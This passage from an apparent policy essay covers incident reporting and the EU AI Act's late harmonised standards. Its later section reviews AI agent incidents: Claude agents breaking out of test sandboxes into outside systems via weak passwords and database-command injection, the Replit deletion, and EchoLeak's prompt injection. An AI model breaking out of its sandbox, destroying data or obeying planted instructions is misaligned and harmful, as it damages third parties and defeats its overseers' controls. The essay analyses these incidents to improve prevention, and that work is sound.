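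A victim that does notice may not know which developer to contact. Hugging Face could have written to every developer with a reporting channel, but reporting to a single public office that passed the details on to all of them would be quicker. Each developer could then search its logs for the reported addresses and times. The office would need only a short common form, which a committee could write now and revise later.

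### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms, including those on logging and human oversight in Articles 12 and 14. Lawmakers relied on harmonised standards to supply the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. If the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives "presumption of conformity", as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so regulators presume that a company following it complies with the part of the law it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to work out for themselves what an adequate log looks like.

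A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives the early history, and official documents supply most of the rest:

| Date | Standards | Law |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 | Lawmakers are still negotiating the Act |
| July 2024 | Work continues | EU publishes the Act |
| Spring 2025 | Commission moves the deadline to August 2026 | High-risk duties are due to start the same month |
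| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree to speed up the work | |
| November 2025 | | Commission proposes a delay |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first harmonised standard | EU adopts the delay |
| October 2026 | The first standard gains presumption of conformity | |

The new deadline left companies no time to apply the standards before the duties began. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its public consultation went well, and to deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* still described the standards as "long-overdue".

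The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), of 8 July, delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It took effect on 27 July, six days before those duties were due to start. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who gets public benefits, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

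The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with these dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again.

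EN 18286, the standard that CEN and CENELEC adopted in July, covers quality management, or how a company organises, documents and checks its work. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development. CEN-CENELEC's entry for the cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, gives January 2027 as the forecast publication date. If the Commission again takes three months to recognise it, companies will have about eight months to apply it.

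The drawbacks of the delay also last beyond December 2027. Under the European Union regulation, a company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. Some suppliers may therefore hurry to sell an old design and then avoid improving it.

Supporters of early standards can say that Europe started too late. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but didn't request standards until two years later. EN 18286 took 38 months from request to adoption. At the same pace, a request in April 2021 would have produced the standard by June 2024, before the EU published the Act.

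A sceptic can use the same dates to argue that the mistake was attaching a legal deadline to standards that nobody could write in time. The Commission made its request 14 months before the Act was published, so the committee had to interpret a law that was still changing. It also had only 23 months, when ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. On this view, starting in 2021 would have meant working from an even rougher draft of the law.

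The sceptic is right about the deadline. But immature technology can't explain all of the delay, because quality management is one of the most familiar subjects in standardisation and its standard still took over three years. Lawmakers blamed delays in setting up national authorities as well as missing standards, so the August date might have been postponed even if every standard had been ready.

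Europe's most avoidable mistake was probably giving such different duties the same start date. A company may well need a new standard to show that a system is accurate enough, but it can keep its logs for six months or fit a stop button without one. Lawmakers postponed all of these duties, though they could have started the simpler ones in August 2026.

### Missing standards or ignored advice?

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome of incidents like these. The details mostly support this. Claude got into its victims' systems through weak passwords, pages that required no login, and the old trick of typing database commands into a web form. Anthropic admitted that its testing had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Engineers knew how to avoid these mistakes long before anyone proposed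 a standard for AI agents.

Limits on the task are the exception, because they are the only technical measure in the October practices for which there was no existing guidance to cite. An agent-specific standard might therefore have helped, though less than a locked network would have.

However, people ignored good advice, which is also a reason to put it in a standard that somebody enforces. By the end of August, a month after its first report, Anthropic had written practices for outside organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards. It asked them to seal the sandbox by default and check it before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise is solvable, state what is out of bounds and monitor the agent live. Anthropic resumed outside testing only with these practices in place. Writing them didn't take years of research, so Anthropic could probably have done it before January.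 But the same advice in a government document might have changed little unless a contract required people to follow it or an audit checked that they did.

The incidents divide roughly into those caused by ignoring good practice and those caused by gaps in knowledge. Most of the harm in the Claude incidents and the Replit deletion came from ignoring good practice. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its models used an unknown vulnerability, but Axios reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. EchoLeak comes closest to a gap in knowledge, since nobody can reliably stop a model from obeying instructions in a stranger's text, but blocking outside images would have closed the route it used.

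These are judgements about a handful of cases, and better data could test them. For each incident, an investigator would need to record whether a written requirement already covered the failure, whether the organisation said it followed that requirement, and how long it took to detect the failure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the four Claude incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. ISO and IEC are also developing a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, on what data to include in reports of AI incidents.

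Investigators also need to know how many runs went well. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review included a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose a standard would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the improvement from luck, researchers would need enough runs to expect about 46 break-ins without the standard and 23 with it:

46 × 23,500 ≈ 1.1 million runs in each group

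The real number would be higher, because runs of the same test tend to fail together, as four of Opus 4.7's runs did. Near-misses are probably much more common than break-ins, so counting them would give an answer sooner. If near-misses were ten times as common, about 110,000 runs in each group would be enough.

A simple count of incidents could still mislead, because organisations that keep good logs find more of their own incidents. An agency that follows Oklahoma's standard might report ten near-misses while an agency with no logs reports none. Researchers would have to look for incidents in the same way at both agencies, or stage harmless ones and see how many each catches. Oklahoma is a good place to start. Its agencies had to register their more autonomous agents by 28 October, so the state should at least know how many of these it has.
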